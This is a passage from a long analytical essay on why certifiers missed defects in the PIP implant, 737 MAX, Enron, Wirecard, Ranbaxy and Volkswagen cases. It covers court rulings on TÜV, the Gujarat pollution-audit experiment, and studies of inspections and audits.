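In December 2011 the French government advised surgeons to offer removal of PIP implants even to women without symptoms. Afssaps reviewed 501 preventive removals and found neither a faulty implant nor a complication in 467 of them. Those women had surgery because nobody could tell from PIP's records which gel an implant contained.

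### The Schmitt ruling

Elisabeth Schmitt received PIP implants in Germany in December 2008 and had them removed in 2012. She sued TÜV for €40,000, arguing that it would have discovered the unapproved silicone if it had looked at PIP's delivery notes and invoices. Two German courts rejected her claim. Germany's Federal Court of Justice then asked the EU's Court of Justice what the medical devices directive required of a notified body.

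The Court of Justice held on 16 February 2017 that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced visits, examine devices or examine the manufacturer's business records. The directive gave it the power to do these things but left it some discretion. If evidence suggested that a device might not comply, however, the notified body had to take "all the steps necessary" to fulfil its obligations. Otherwise, the Court reasoned, the body's duty to suspend or withdraw unjustified certificates would be meaningless.

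The German appeal court had said that TÜV's work was not meant to protect patients. The EU Court of Justice disagreed, but left each country's law to decide when patients could claim compensation from a notified body. In June 2017 Germany's Federal Court of Justice dismissed Schmitt's claim because it found no evidence that TÜV had been given cause for suspicion.

Under this rule, a certifier must look harder if it has evidence of a problem, but it may find that evidence only by looking harder. A certifier that examines less is therefore less likely to acquire the duty to look harder.

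### The French cases against TÜV

French courts applied the same directive, and most of them eventually reached the opposite result.

| Date | Court | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| November 2013 | Toulon commercial court | TÜV must make provisional payments of €3,400 each to about 1,700 women. |
| July 2015 | Aix-en-Provence appeal court | TÜV committed no fault. |
| October 2018 | Cour de cassation | The Paris appeal court must hear the case again. |
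| February 2021 | Aix-en-Provence appeal court, in a second case | TÜV is liable. |
| May 2021 | Paris appeal court | TÜV is liable, but only for September 2006 to April 2010. |
| May 2023 | Cour de cassation | TÜV was at fault, but the Lyon appeal court must reconsider the compensation in the second Aix case. |

By the time TÜV won in 2015, it had already paid the women €5.8 million (Le Quotidien du Médecin, *Prothèses mammaires PIP*, 2015). The Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence (2021) described its later decision as the first by an appeal court to hold TÜV responsible. That case involved more than 13,000 women (DW, *PIP breast implants*, 2021). The Cour d'appel de Paris (2021) set provisional payments of €3,000 to €6,000 per woman.

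TÜV argued that it had done what the law and professional standards required by auditing periodically and checking samples of the paperwork. It said that comparing gel purchases with production would have been complicated, because auditors would have had to pick out one gel among many raw materials, work out how much each type of implant needed, and allow for existing stocks. It saw no reason to do this without signs of a problem, and PIP's reported rupture rate from 2002 to 2007 was close to that of other manufacturers.

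The Cour de cassation was not persuaded. TÜV's auditors had checked PIP's purchasing department from November 2004 onwards, and had told criminal investigators that checking the supply of raw materials was one of the first steps. A year without any purchases of the only approved gel was an obvious anomaly that should have prompted a surprise visit. Simply asking NuSil how much it had delivered would have confirmed that PIP was using something else.

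The German and French courts differed partly because they had different facts before them. The German case proceeded on the basis that TÜV had never inspected PIP's business records. The French judges had evidence that TÜV's auditors had checked the purchasing department and missed what the figures showed. It would be perverse if a certifier could avoid liability by not inspecting the records at all.

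The Cour de cassation found a contradiction in the Aix judgment. The appeal court had held TÜV responsible for implants from April 2001 onward, although it accepted that the fraud began in late 2002 and that TÜV should have noticed the discrepancy in November 2004. TÜV could hardly be blamed for failing to prevent sales made before then.

More recent rulings follow the same principle. Bandon-Tourret and Clarac (2025), in *Product Liability and Safety 2025*, cite decisions of the Cour de cassation from 31 January and 5 June 2024. According to their summary, the certifier could be liable because it should have made inspections, either unannounced or prompted by the facts, that could have revealed the defect.

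The patients' broader complaint is that a woman choosing an implant could reasonably take the CE mark to mean that someone independent had checked what was inside it. The French rulings do not fully address this, because they depend on PIP's careless bookkeeping. If PIP had invented NuSil purchases to match its production, TÜV might well have had no duty to investigate, and the women would have received the same implants.

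### Surprise visits and sample tests

In September 2013 the European Commission recommended that notified bodies make unannounced visits to manufacturers at least once every three years, and more often for high-risk devices. Auditors were to check a recently made device, preferably taken from the production line, against the design file. The recommendation was not binding, and after the Schmitt ruling, Pharma Intelligence's *EU Court Ruling Throws Confusion On Need For Notified Body Unannounced Inspections* reported uncertainty about whether such visits were necessary.

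The Medical Devices Regulation, which the EU adopted in 2017 and has applied since May 2021, made unannounced visits compulsory. A notified body must make at least one every five years and keep its plan for these visits secret from the manufacturer. It must also test samples from the factory or the market. For the highest-risk devices, it must test essential materials and, where appropriate, check that the quantities bought match the number of devices made. TÜV's failure to notice such a mismatch was central to the French cases.

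If a certifier had made a surprise visit to PIP just before October 2002, the minimum of one every five years would not have required another until autumn 2007. A sample test could also have missed the fraud, since PIP did use NuSil gel in some models.

Little published evidence shows whether the new visits and tests catch more defective devices. The French medical journal Prescrire, commenting on the 2023 judgments, still considered CE marking insufficient protection and expected the stronger powers to take several years to have an effect. A 2023 amendment also allowed many older devices to stay on the market under their existing certificates until the end of 2027 or 2028.

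Before these reforms, from September 2010, Afssaps inspected the other companies selling silicone breast implants in France and had its laboratories test implants and raw materials that its inspectors had collected. It found faults in technical files, manufacturing and the control of raw materials. Of the six manufacturers it inspected, it formally ordered two to comply with the rules and threatened a third with restrictions because that company had not told its notified body about major changes. It let all the implants stay on the market after the companies promised corrections.

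## Why did the records not reveal the defects?

In two days at PIP's factory, inspectors found a substitution that TÜV's audits had missed for more than seven years. PIP had falsified its records, but forgery explains only some of the five cases. Enron's papers were often incomplete, and Boeing's main error was in its assumptions about how pilots would behave rather than in its account of its own work.

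| Case | What the certifier approved | Evidence it accepted | Who controlled the evidence | Type of failure | What exposed the defect | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 737 MAX | An aircraft design | Safety assessments and findings by Boeing employees | Boeing | Mainly ineffective process | Two crashes | About 20 months from certificate to first crash |
| Enron | Annual accounts | Contracts and internal controls | Enron, with advice from Andersen | Process not followed, and ineffective process | Falling asset and share prices, then press reports | Over two years from the first partnership deal |
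| Wirecard | Annual accounts | Contracts, signed confirmations and trustee documents | Wirecard, its partners and the trustee | Mainly false record | Press reports, then replies from banks | Over four years from EY's 2016 memo |
| Ranbaxy | Generic drugs | Test results in applications | Ranbaxy and laboratories it paid | Mainly false record | A former employee's letter to the FDA | Nearly eight years from the letter to the guilty plea |
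| PIP | A quality system and, from 2004, a design file | Procedures and batch records | PIP | Mainly false record | Surgeons' reports, a tip-off and an inspection | About seven and a half years, if the fraud began in October 2002 |

The times are measured from different events because nobody knows exactly when some of the failures began. None of the five discoveries started with the certifier's routine reading of the file. Ranbaxy comes closest to an exception, because a WHO inspection prompted the company's internal review, but the FDA learned of the wider problem from Thakur.

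### Cases that fit more than one type

The PIP case fits two types, because the maker's records were false and the certifier's process was ineffective. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that the directive gave the certifier, TÜV, no general duty to examine implants or business records. TÜV could therefore do everything the directive routinely required and still certify a bad implant. Ranbaxy also fits two types, because one of its written procedures allowed staff to discard raw data.

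Enron's officers skipped many of the controls on its partnership deals, and the controls tested whether the price was fair, not whether the sale was real.

The 737 MAX is the clearest case of an ineffective process, though it was not purely that. In 2015, one of the Boeing employees who made findings on the FAA's behalf asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. In 2016, one of them raised concerns about false sensor readings and whether pilots could cope with repeated activations. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found that Boeing did not properly address the 2016 concerns and that the employee did not tell the FAA about them. The committee documented four instances in which these delegates failed to represent the FAA's interests, though it accepted that not all of them broke the rules.

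The case included a false record unrelated to the certificate. A Lion Air mechanic had replaced the left angle-of-attack sensor the day before the first crash. Investigators later rejected the photographs he supplied as proof because they showed a different plane.

Tamper-proof logs might have stopped Ranbaxy from misdating its stability tests, but they would not have corrected Boeing's assumption about pilots.

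### When one party writes all the documents

Suppose an auditor at PIP reads a design file, a batch record and a laboratory report that all name the same medical gel. PIP wrote all three, and a company that is hiding something takes care to keep its papers consistent, so the records would agree whatever was in the implants. Their agreement would be strong evidence if three unconnected people had written them, because three people are unlikely to make the same mistake independently.

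Some invented numbers illustrate how little such a review may be worth. Take 1,000 products, of which 100 are defective, so the chance that any one of them is defective is 10%. All 900 sound products pass a review of their files, and so do 90 of the defective ones. The chance that a product which passed is defective is then

90 / (90 + 900) ≈ 9.1%.

Now suppose that the certifier instead runs an independent test, which catches 80 of the 100 defective products and never fails a sound one. Only 20 defective products pass, and the chance falls to

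20 / (20 + 900) ≈ 2.2%.

A second check may or may not help, depending on whether it can catch what the other one missed.

| Checks passed | Defective products that pass, out of 100 | Chance that a product which passed is defective |
|---|---|---|
| One file review | 90 | 9.1% |
| Two file reviews with independent sources | 81 | 8.3% |
| Two file reviews of the same documents | 90 | 9.1% |
| One independent test | 20 | 2.2% |
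| Two tests with independent errors | 4 | 0.4% |
| Two tests with the same blind spot | 20 | 2.2% |

The rows for shared sources show the worst case, in which every defective product that passes one check also passes the other. Real checks usually fall between this case and full independence. Even with fully independent sources, it would take 16 of these file reviews to do better than a single test. Real file reviews may be less informative still, because sound products sometimes fail them over clerical errors, which makes a pass weaker evidence that a product is sound.

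Separate product tests can also rely on samples from the same source. PIP supplied the five implants that Afssaps tested in 2001, so a second laboratory analysing the same five would have learned nothing about the implants PIP did not send.

The shared source can also be a mistaken assumption, which can mislead without anyone lying. Boeing's hazard grade, its use of a single sensor and the FAA's decision to keep the MAX flying after the first crash all depended on the belief that pilots would recognise the failure and respond correctly. That belief was wrong, which undermined all three judgements even though they looked separate.

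A failed file review is much more informative than a passed one. In the invented example only defective products fail, so a single failure proves that the product is defective. The real files also contained useful contradictions. PIP had bought no approved gel in 2004, and Ranbaxy had run tests on the same day when they should have been months apart. Reading records for such contradictions is worthwhile, but a careful forger removes them. If all 100 defective products passed the review, the certifier would learn nothing from a pass.

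### Formal structure and actual work

The arithmetic shows why the documents were weak evidence, but not why experienced professionals accepted them. *Institutionalized Organizations* (Meyer and Rowan, 1977) offers a general explanation, arguing that organisations adopt many of their departments, policies and procedures because courts, governments and the public regard these as proper. Adopting them brings an organisation legitimacy and resources, whether or not they improve its work.

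Official rules often suit the work badly, so organisations let practice depart from the rules, which Meyer and Rowan called *decoupling*. A strict inspection would expose the gap, so organisations keep inspections few and ceremonial, and people assume that everyone else is acting competently and in good faith. According to Meyer and Rowan, outsiders such as accrediting agencies, boards of trustees and government agencies also accept an organisation's credentials at face value.

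This describes Enron very well, from its pre-ticked approval sheets to the directors' confidence in controls that they barely checked.

The decoupling theory fits the manufacturers less well. Meyer and Rowan expected decoupling mainly where results are hard to judge, as in schools, and closer control where customers can evaluate what they get. A laboratory can analyse a tablet or an implant. Patients can't, so for them an implant may be as hard to judge as an education. Meyer and Rowan did say that a product's technical properties do not permanently settle how easily it can be judged. But if any product can count as hard to judge, it is difficult to say which cases would contradict the theory.

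The theory also does little to explain deliberate fraud. Decoupling may help explain why TÜV trusted PIP's paperwork, but not why PIP falsified it. Meyer and Rowan described the confidence that ceremony produces as "in no way fraudulent", since it binds people to do their best behind the scenes, whereas PIP's employees were hiding gel from auditors.

Boeing and the FAA mostly carried out the official steps, so a gap between rules and practice cannot be the main explanation for why the MAX's defects went undetected. A later review of the research, *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, distinguishes that gap from one between means and ends, where people follow a policy that does not achieve its purpose. The first gap corresponds closely to a process that was not followed, and the second to an ineffective process. The review argues that the second is more common and that researchers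 have overlooked it. It also predicts that organisations with the second gap will become more complex and keep reforming themselves. The dozens of recommendations made to Boeing and the FAA since the crashes fit that prediction, but they are weak evidence for it, because almost any theory would predict recommendations after two crashes that killed 346 people.

### Checking the system of checks

In *The Audit Society*, first published in 1997, the accounting scholar Michael Power (1999) traced the growth of auditing to political demands for accountability. He argued that these demands exceeded what audits could deliver, and that organisations increasingly presented their performance in a form that auditors could check. *The Internal Control Explosion*, an article on research into company controls, summarises the change he described as a shift "from auditing outcomes to auditing systems". An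 auditor of systems examines the organisation's own checks on itself.

TÜV mainly checked whether PIP had a sound system for checking its own implants. Similarly, the FAA oversaw a unit of Boeing employees who reviewed the work of Boeing engineers, and Enron's directors relied on Andersen's opinion of the company's controls. Each arrangement added a layer of checking that seemed to make the result safer, but the people in that layer got much of their information from the layer below.

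Ranbaxy and Wirecard are poor fits because the FDA and EY were both examining supposed outcomes. The FDA read what appeared to be test results for the drugs themselves, and EY tested some of Wirecard's figures.

In *Twenty-five years of the audit society*, Power (2024) responded to critics who said his book concentrated on Britain and did not explain the mechanism. They also said it tended to "sample on the dependent variable", that is, to pick cases where the expected effect had already appeared. That criticism applies equally to an argument built on five scandals.

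### Payment and dependence

A simpler explanation is that certifiers do not closely examine the companies that pay them. At all five companies, the certificate or approval depended on findings by people the company paid or employed.

Boeing's 2016 survey of the employees who made findings for the FAA supports this explanation. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, 39% of respondents perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. The survey measured perceptions, but Boeing had little reason to exaggerate the problem. In a 2021 audit, the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General concluded that the arrangement did not ensure these employees were adequately independent.

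But payment cannot explain all five cases. The FDA reviewers who approved Ranbaxy's drugs did not work for Ranbaxy. Afssaps did not depend on PIP's fees, yet it went nine years without inspecting the factory. Conversely, Wirecard's supervisory board hired KPMG, and KPMG still refused to vouch for the partner business. KPMG's assignment was unusual, though. The board had asked it to investigate specific allegations of fraud, so it could hardly have taken the papers on trust. Case histories can't separate these influences well, and experiments that change how auditors are paid are a better guide to the effect of payment.

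Downer (2009) argues in *Watching the Watchmaker* that the FAA also delegates because it lacks the expertise to do without delegation. One of his examples is the test in which engineers fire birds from a cannon into a running engine. The FAA specifies a speed of 200 knots, although airliners may fly at up to 250 knots at low altitude. It maintains that a faster bird would put less stress on the fan blades, but the pilots' association doubts this. Judging who is right requires detailed knowledge of how the blades break, and the engineers who design them are the most likely to have it.

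Downer reports that by 1989 the FAA had delegated practically all the certification work on the 747-400's flight management system because its staff did not know the system well enough. Between 1980 and 1992, the number of delegates per FAA certification employee rose from about 3 to 11. He concludes that the agency quietly assesses the people who build aircraft instead of the aircraft themselves. If he is right, paying the delegates from public funds might make them more independent, but it would not give FAA staff the knowledge to check their work.

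The MAX case supports Downer's account only in part. Boeing's delegates had the inside knowledge he describes, and before the crashes they raised the right concerns about the sensor and the repeated activations. But the arrangement failed because the 2016 concerns never reached the FAA. The committee's evidence does not show whether the delegate kept quiet because of pressure, loyalty or a belief that Boeing had dealt with the matter.

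All five certifiers depended on the certified party for information. This dependence seems a better general explanation than payment, because it also applies to the FDA and Afssaps, and it is sometimes easier to fix. EY could have asked the bank, and TÜV the gel supplier, regardless of who paid them, but the FAA had no such third party to ask about pilots' reactions to MCAS.

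## How reliable are process checks when they are measured?

Five scandals cannot show how often process checks fail, because accurate audits attracted no attention. To estimate a failure rate, researchers have to compare the checker's findings with an independent measure at many sites, whether or not the check failed there. The closest study is a field experiment on pollution auditors in Gujarat, India, in which independent staff measured the factories' pollution again soon after the auditors left.

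### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996, Gujarat has required factories with a high potential for pollution to submit a yearly audit. Each factory chooses and pays a private audit firm. The auditor visits for about a day in each of three seasons, measures pollutants in the wastewater and the boiler chimney, and reports the results to the state regulator. The regulator therefore gets the measurements secondhand from a firm the factory hired, much as the FDA got reports from laboratories that drugmakers had hired.

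The scheme's formal safeguards were strong. Audit teams needed scientific qualifications, each team could audit at most 15 factories a year, and no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row. The regulator could strike off an auditor for filing a false report. But factories reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013, *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*). A proper audit of a typical textile factory would have cost the auditor about 40,000 rupees, so some auditors were presumably not taking all the samples.

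The researchers worked with the regulator in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. They randomly assigned half of the factories to a reformed scheme and left the rest under the old rules. After they removed factories that turned out not to need an audit, 233 were in the reformed scheme and 240 were under the old rules. The reformed scheme ran through 2009 and 2010 and made four changes:

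- The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random, and the factory had to accept the choice.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the sampling and leave a small profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges returned unannounced to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, typically about ten days after the audit. Auditors knew that this might happen but not where.
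- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Towards the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at some of the factories under the old rules, so the researchers could compare auditors' readings with those of independent staff in both groups.

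Under the old rules, the discrepancy was largest for particulate matter, the fine dust that leaves a boiler chimney. Auditors reported that 93% of factories were within the legal limit, including 73% that were between 75% and 100% of it. The colleges found only 19% of factories in that range and 59% above the limit. If factories had been controlling their emissions to stay just within the limit, the colleges would have found the same cluster. The colleges also found more very clean factories than the auditors did, probably because it was cheaper for auditors to write down a number just under the limit than to take a measurement.

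In the reformed scheme, auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit. Some false reporting continued. For particulate matter, auditors put 39% of factories in the narrow band, while the colleges found 14% there.

Nine audit firms worked in both groups in the first year, and 15 did in the second. These firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading within the limit at factories in the reformed scheme than at factories under the old rules. The improvement therefore did not come merely from attracting more honest firms.

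About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower in the reformed group than in the other group, mostly because of cleaner wastewater. Capping the top 1% of readings reduces the difference to 0.11, because a few factories under the old rules were extremely dirty. Duflo and colleagues argue against capping these readings, because those factories had a history of violations and their other samples were also far above average.

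The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed, because the reductions came from the worst polluters. These factories were the most likely to be penalized if their pollution was reported accurately. When the regulator's own inspectors found a reading more than ten times the limit, the regulator threatened closure or cut off the factory's utilities in over 70% of cases. For readings less than 1.5 times the limit, it did so in under 10%.

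### Which of the changes mattered?

The experiment cannot fully separate the effects of the changes, because every factory in the reformed scheme got all of them. Measuring each change separately would have required several more groups, too many for 473 factories. Some changes may work only in combination. If a central fund pays the auditor but the factory still chooses the firm, auditors still benefit from a reputation for leniency. Similarly, an auditor can accept a higher fee and keep inventing readings if the regulator never repeats any to check them.

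There are two clues about the separate effects. Reported pollution in the reformed group had been falling during the first year, but it jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other group when accuracy began to affect pay. This suggests that the bonus made auditors more honest. However, the researchers also reassigned auditors to factories at the start of each year, so the jump could have come from that or from another change made at the same time. Separately, auditors working under the old rules became more accurate after a college retook readings at one of their client factories. Factories were still paying those auditors, so the risk of exposure may matter even without a change in payment.

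The experiment is therefore good evidence that auditors' incentives affect what they report, but weaker evidence about the effect of payment alone. A regulator that set up a central fund without the repeat measurements might not get the same result.

The result also may not hold as well elsewhere. The factories were not a biased sample of those in the two regions, but Gujarat's audit system may have been unusually bad, since the regulator, the auditors and the factories all agreed before the experiment that the audits were unreliable. The experiment lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues acknowledge that the colleges might eventually have started colluding with the auditors.

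The reform cost an estimated $1,300 or so per factory and brought benefits of about $7,300, though these estimates rest on many assumptions. In 2015, Gujarat began requiring random assignment of auditors, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) points out that India's 2025 national audit rules do not mention the conflict of interest created by how auditors are paid.

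### Do inspections predict recalls?

Few other researchers have been able to send someone to measure again, but they can wait and see which inspected factories later have to recall their products. Ball, Siemsen and Shah (2017) did this for the medical device industry over seven years in *Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?* They used a statistical model to estimate how a plant's recall *hazard*, the rate at which it has recalls, varied with the result of its last inspection and the number of times the investigator had been there before.

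Inspection results predicted recalls, which is evidence in favour of process checks. But they became less reliable predictors as the investigator got to know the plant. The recall hazard was 21% higher after an investigator's second visit than after the first, and 57% higher after the third than after the first, regardless of what the inspection found. The 57% figure is less certain because the study's appendix lists only 171 third visits among 4,767 inspections.

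Familiarity may make investigators less alert or more trusting. Alternatively, agencies may send the same person back to troublesome plants, which would have more recalls anyway. That could explain the higher hazard, but it less easily explains why a bad inspection result would stop predicting a recall. Ball and colleagues recommend rotating investigators.

Recalls are an imperfect measure of quality, because a conscientious company may recall a product that a careless one would leave on sale, and an undiscovered defect leads to no recall. Patients had PIP's unapproved gel in their bodies for years before the company's implants came off the market.

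Auditors who check working conditions for big brands show a similar pattern. Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, analysed nearly 17,000 audits of nearly 6,000 suppliers around the world, each against a code of conduct. Short and colleagues found that audit teams reported fewer violations in four circumstances:

- Someone on the team had audited that supplier before.
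- The team had less experience or training.
- Every member of the team was a man.
- The supplier paid for the audit instead of the buyer.

No one independently re-audited these suppliers, so fewer reported violations could mean that auditors missed more or that there was less to find. A supplier might have fixed its problems after the first visit, and suppliers that pay for their own audits may differ from the rest. Real differences between factories are a less plausible explanation for the effect of audit team composition, because there is no obvious reason why factories visited by poorly trained auditors would treat their workers better. The result for payment agrees with the Gujarat experiment, which randomly assigned which factories paid their auditors.

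### Surprise inspections in India

PIP and Ranbaxy had used advance warning of inspections to prepare for them. In January 2014, the FDA began a pilot programme in India to test inspections with little or no notice. The FDA booked the inspectors' travel through the US embassy, whereas foreign plants had often arranged it before.

In an extract from her book *Bottle of Lies*, Eban (2019) describes the first surprise visit, to a Ranbaxy plant in northern India. The FDA had planned it for a Monday but feared a leak and moved it to Sunday. The inspectors found dozens of workers backdating forms for the following day, and a notebook that listed the documents they still had to forge. Another company's plant had perfect records of sterility tests on samples that did not exist.

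Eban reports that the share of inspections with the FDA's most serious result, "Official Action Indicated", rose by almost 60% under the pilot. This is a relative increase, so a rate of 10% would have become about 16%. It also overstates the effect of surprise because, according to the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *E&C Republicans Press FDA Over Inadequate Inspection of Drug Manufacturing*, the FDA chose sites that it believed had significant problems. Inspectors would probably have found more violations at those plants even on announced visits. The Sunday visit is better evidence than the percentage, because inspectors saw workers preparing the papers for an inspection they expected the next day.

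The FDA ended the pilot in July 2015 and later said only that it had decided to do so after an evaluation. It started another in March 2022. This time the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, had pressed it to plan in advance how it would judge the results. A later update to GAO's *Drug Safety* (2022) records that the FDA gave GAO an evaluation of the first phase in April 2023, but does not give the findings. By May 2024 the FDA had carried out 114 pilot inspections in India, 94 of them unannounced, according to NSF's *US FDA expanded use of unannounced inspections outside of the USA* (2025). In January 2025 the FDA was still evaluating the pilot's interim results, according to Pharma Manufacturing's *FDA's inspections of foreign drug manufacturers remain challenged*. That May it announced that it would use unannounced inspections in more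 countries.

Unannounced inspections do not help much if the inspector misses the problems. The House Energy and Commerce Committee (2024) examined FDA inspections in India and China from 2014 to April 2024, counting only inspectors who had done at least ten in one of the two countries. Sixteen inspectors made more than 325 visits in India in total and found problems every time. Two others made 24 visits there between them and never found any. Another inspector found nothing wrong in 20 of 23 inspections in China, but found problems in almost half of their US inspections over the same period.

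The committee picked out the most extreme cases, and the FDA does not assign inspectors at random. Some may specialise in plants already under suspicion. Even so, the gap is too wide to be explained by chance. The committee also looked at three inspectors known for thoroughness, who gave Indian plants a clean result at most 9.5% of the time. If one plant in ten were really clean, an inspector who visited ten plants at random would have a one in ten billion chance (0.1¹⁰) of finding them all clean. The committee raised the possibility of bribery but presented no evidence of it.

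Trends in inspection results are just as hard to interpret. Between 2015 and 2025, the share of Indian inspections that ended in the most serious result fell from 12% to 8%, and Vision IAS's *India's drugmakers show fewer side effects under harsher USFDA scrutiny* (2026) presents this as a sign of better manufacturing. The House committee looked at a similar fall, from 39.7% in 2019 to 17.8% in 2023 among inspections prompted by a specific concern, and suspected that the FDA had become more lenient because it feared drug shortages. Inspection results alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right, because they depend on both how good the plants are and how strict the inspectors are.

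Harm to patients is a more independent measure. *Are All Generic Drugs Created Equal?* (In Joon Noh and colleagues, 2025) compared reports of serious side effects for generics made in India with those for equivalent generics made in the United States, and found 54% more for the Indian ones. One of the researchers suggested to SciTechDaily that advance notice of foreign inspections was a key reason. That is plausible, but the two countries differ in much more than how the FDA inspects their factories. Doctors and patients also choose which side effects to report.

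### The case for process certification

The most popular form of process certification is ISO 9001, an international standard for quality management systems. A certified company has satisfied an outside auditor that it documents its procedures, checks that staff follow them and corrects mistakes. *Quality Management and Job Quality* (Levine and Toffel, 2010) examined the standard's effects in a matched sample of nearly 1,000 Californian companies. Companies that adopted it were far less likely to go out of business than similar companies that did not. The adopters that survived had faster growth in sales, employment and wages. Their injury rates fell slightly, but their total injury costs did not.

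These substantial differences count against the view that certification is only ceremonial. But companies choose whether to adopt ISO 9001, and a well-run company, or one that has just won a demanding customer, is more likely both to seek the certificate and to grow. Levine and Toffel matched companies on the characteristics they could observe, which would not include everything that makes a manager competent. Sales and survival also don't measure whether products are sound, and Enron's reported revenue grew very fast until shortly before it failed.

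Airliners seem to offer stronger support for process checks. Regulators certify them largely on process evidence, and fatal crashes are very rare, as Hart noted when he introduced the review of the 737 MAX. If certification regularly approved dangerous designs, fatal crashes would almost certainly be more common.

However, it is unclear how much of this safety record is due to certification. Pilot training, maintenance, air traffic control and the investigation of earlier accidents all make flying safer, and there is no similar fleet of uncertified airliners for comparison. Manufacturers also have a commercial reason to build safe planes, because they lose orders after crashes. The record is also partly due to the removal of unsafe planes from service, as when the MAX was grounded. Millions of flights test the planes themselves and expose some of the certifiers' earlier mistakes. Breast implants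 and company accounts are not tested in this way, or are tested much more slowly.

When the pandemic stopped most of the FDA's inspections abroad, researchers could study what happens without them. A study led by the economist Emily Cuddy suggested that the pause may have harmed drug quality, according to *FDA's lack of onsite inspections may have compromised drug quality, study says* (Eglovitch, 2023). If so, even flawed inspections were doing some good. But the pandemic also disrupted supplies and staffing at the same plants, so the effect of the missing inspections is difficult to isolate.

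### How often is a pass wrong?

Of these studies, only the Gujarat experiment allows a direct estimate. The table combines its results for eight air and water pollutants.

| | Old rules | Reformed scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the limit, according to the colleges | 55.7% | 61.5% |
| Readings within the limit, according to the auditors | 84.5% | 66.9% |
| Smallest possible share of the auditors' passes that were wrong | 34% | 8% |
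| Smallest possible share of excessive readings that the auditors passed | 65% | 14% |

The last two rows are calculated from the first two. Under the old rules, the auditors passed 28.8 percentage points more readings than the colleges did, so at least that many passes were wrong if the colleges were right. Those wrong passes make up 34% of all passes (28.8/84.5) and 65% of the readings that were really over the limit (28.8/44.3). The true shares could be higher, because auditors may also have failed some legal readings. Some honest readings would also differ because emissions vary from day to day, but this variation should raise the auditors' figures about as often as it lowers them.

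Under the old rules, a reading had about a 44% chance of being over the limit before an audit, and still at least a 34% chance after a pass. For particulate matter, auditors passed at least 88% of the readings that were over the limit, close to the 90% assumed in the invented example of file reviews. A pass was far more informative under the reformed scheme, although the auditors' task had not changed.

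No comparable figure exists for aircraft designs, company accounts or implants. To get one, someone would have to independently test a random sample of certified products. The recall study shows that inspections carry some information, but it doesn't measure how many defective plants pass. The supply-chain study shows what affects the number of violations auditors report, without establishing how many violations there were.

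The Gujarat figures also cover only some kinds of failure. They measure how often auditors reported a wrong number, whether they invented it or did the work badly. The colleges measured the same pollutants as the auditors, by the same methods, so they would also have missed a harmful discharge of any chemical that was not on the regulator's list.

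## Would testing the product have been enough?

The five scandals in which certifiers trusted paperwork are a reason to test products, but not to ignore the paperwork. Even testers as independent as the colleges in Gujarat can miss a defect that their test does not measure. Volkswagen's diesel cars, contaminated heparin and milk adulterated with melamine all passed standard product tests.

### Volkswagen's diesels

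A carmaker needs a certificate from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) before it can sell a model in the United States. The carmaker runs the emissions tests itself, and the EPA repeats some of them at its own laboratory. The car stands on rollers, a driver follows a prescribed sequence of speeds, and equipment collects the exhaust. The EPA Office of Inspector General's *EPA Did Not Identify Volkswagen Emissions Cheating* (2018) describes five tests, which simulate city driving, highway driving, aggressive driving, hot days and cold days. The city test lasts 1,874 seconds, and anyone can look up the required speeds in the regulations.

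Volkswagen wrote software that detected those sequences. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Second Superseding Indictment* of six Volkswagen managers and employees, the software recognised the regulators' "specific, published drive cycles" and cut back the emission controls whenever the car was not being tested. The EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* reports that about 590,000 cars in the United States had such software and emitted nitrogen oxides, which contribute to smog, at up to 40 times the limit. In January 2017 Volkswagen agreed to plead guilty to three felonies and pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty.

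Unlike many of the auditors' readings in Gujarat, the laboratory results were genuine. The cars ran clean on the rollers, so an independent laboratory repeating the test would have got the same result. Yacobucci (2015) points out in *EPA's In-Use Emissions Testing and Volkswagen's "Defeat Devices"* that the European Union relied more on government testing before sale than the United States did, and its regulators missed the software too.

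Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by testing the cars outside the laboratory. In *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014) describe fitting portable instruments to three diesel cars and driving them over five routes in California. In a later presentation, West Virginia University (2019) identified the cars as a Volkswagen Jetta, a Volkswagen Passat and a BMW X5, and gave the project's award as about $69,387.

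On the road, the Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the limit for nitrogen oxides and the Passat 5 to 20 times. On the city test in a California state laboratory, the same two cars emitted 0.022 and 0.016 grams per kilometre, below the limit of about 0.04. The BMW met the limit on every route except a hilly one, where it emitted about ten times the allowed amount.

A road test could also have missed the problem. On a trip of nearly 4,000 kilometres between California and Washington State, the Passat averaged six times the limit, but it stayed below the limit on some flat stretches at a steady highway speed. A tester who had used only those stretches would have concluded that the car met the limit.

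The road results did not prove that anyone had cheated, and Thompson and colleagues limited their conclusions to the three cars. Volkswagen at first told regulators that it had a software problem that a voluntary recall would fix. The EPA did not accuse the company until September 2015 of using a *defeat device*, a design feature that weakens emission controls in normal driving.

The EPA gave its inspector general three reasons for not finding the software sooner. Diesels were a very small share of American cars, Volkswagen had not disclosed the software, and the agency had relied entirely on the standard tests to check manufacturers' results. The last reason is hard to excuse, because the EPA had been bringing cases over defeat devices since 1973. One of the earliest cases was against Volkswagen, which had failed to disclose two devices on its 1973 models.

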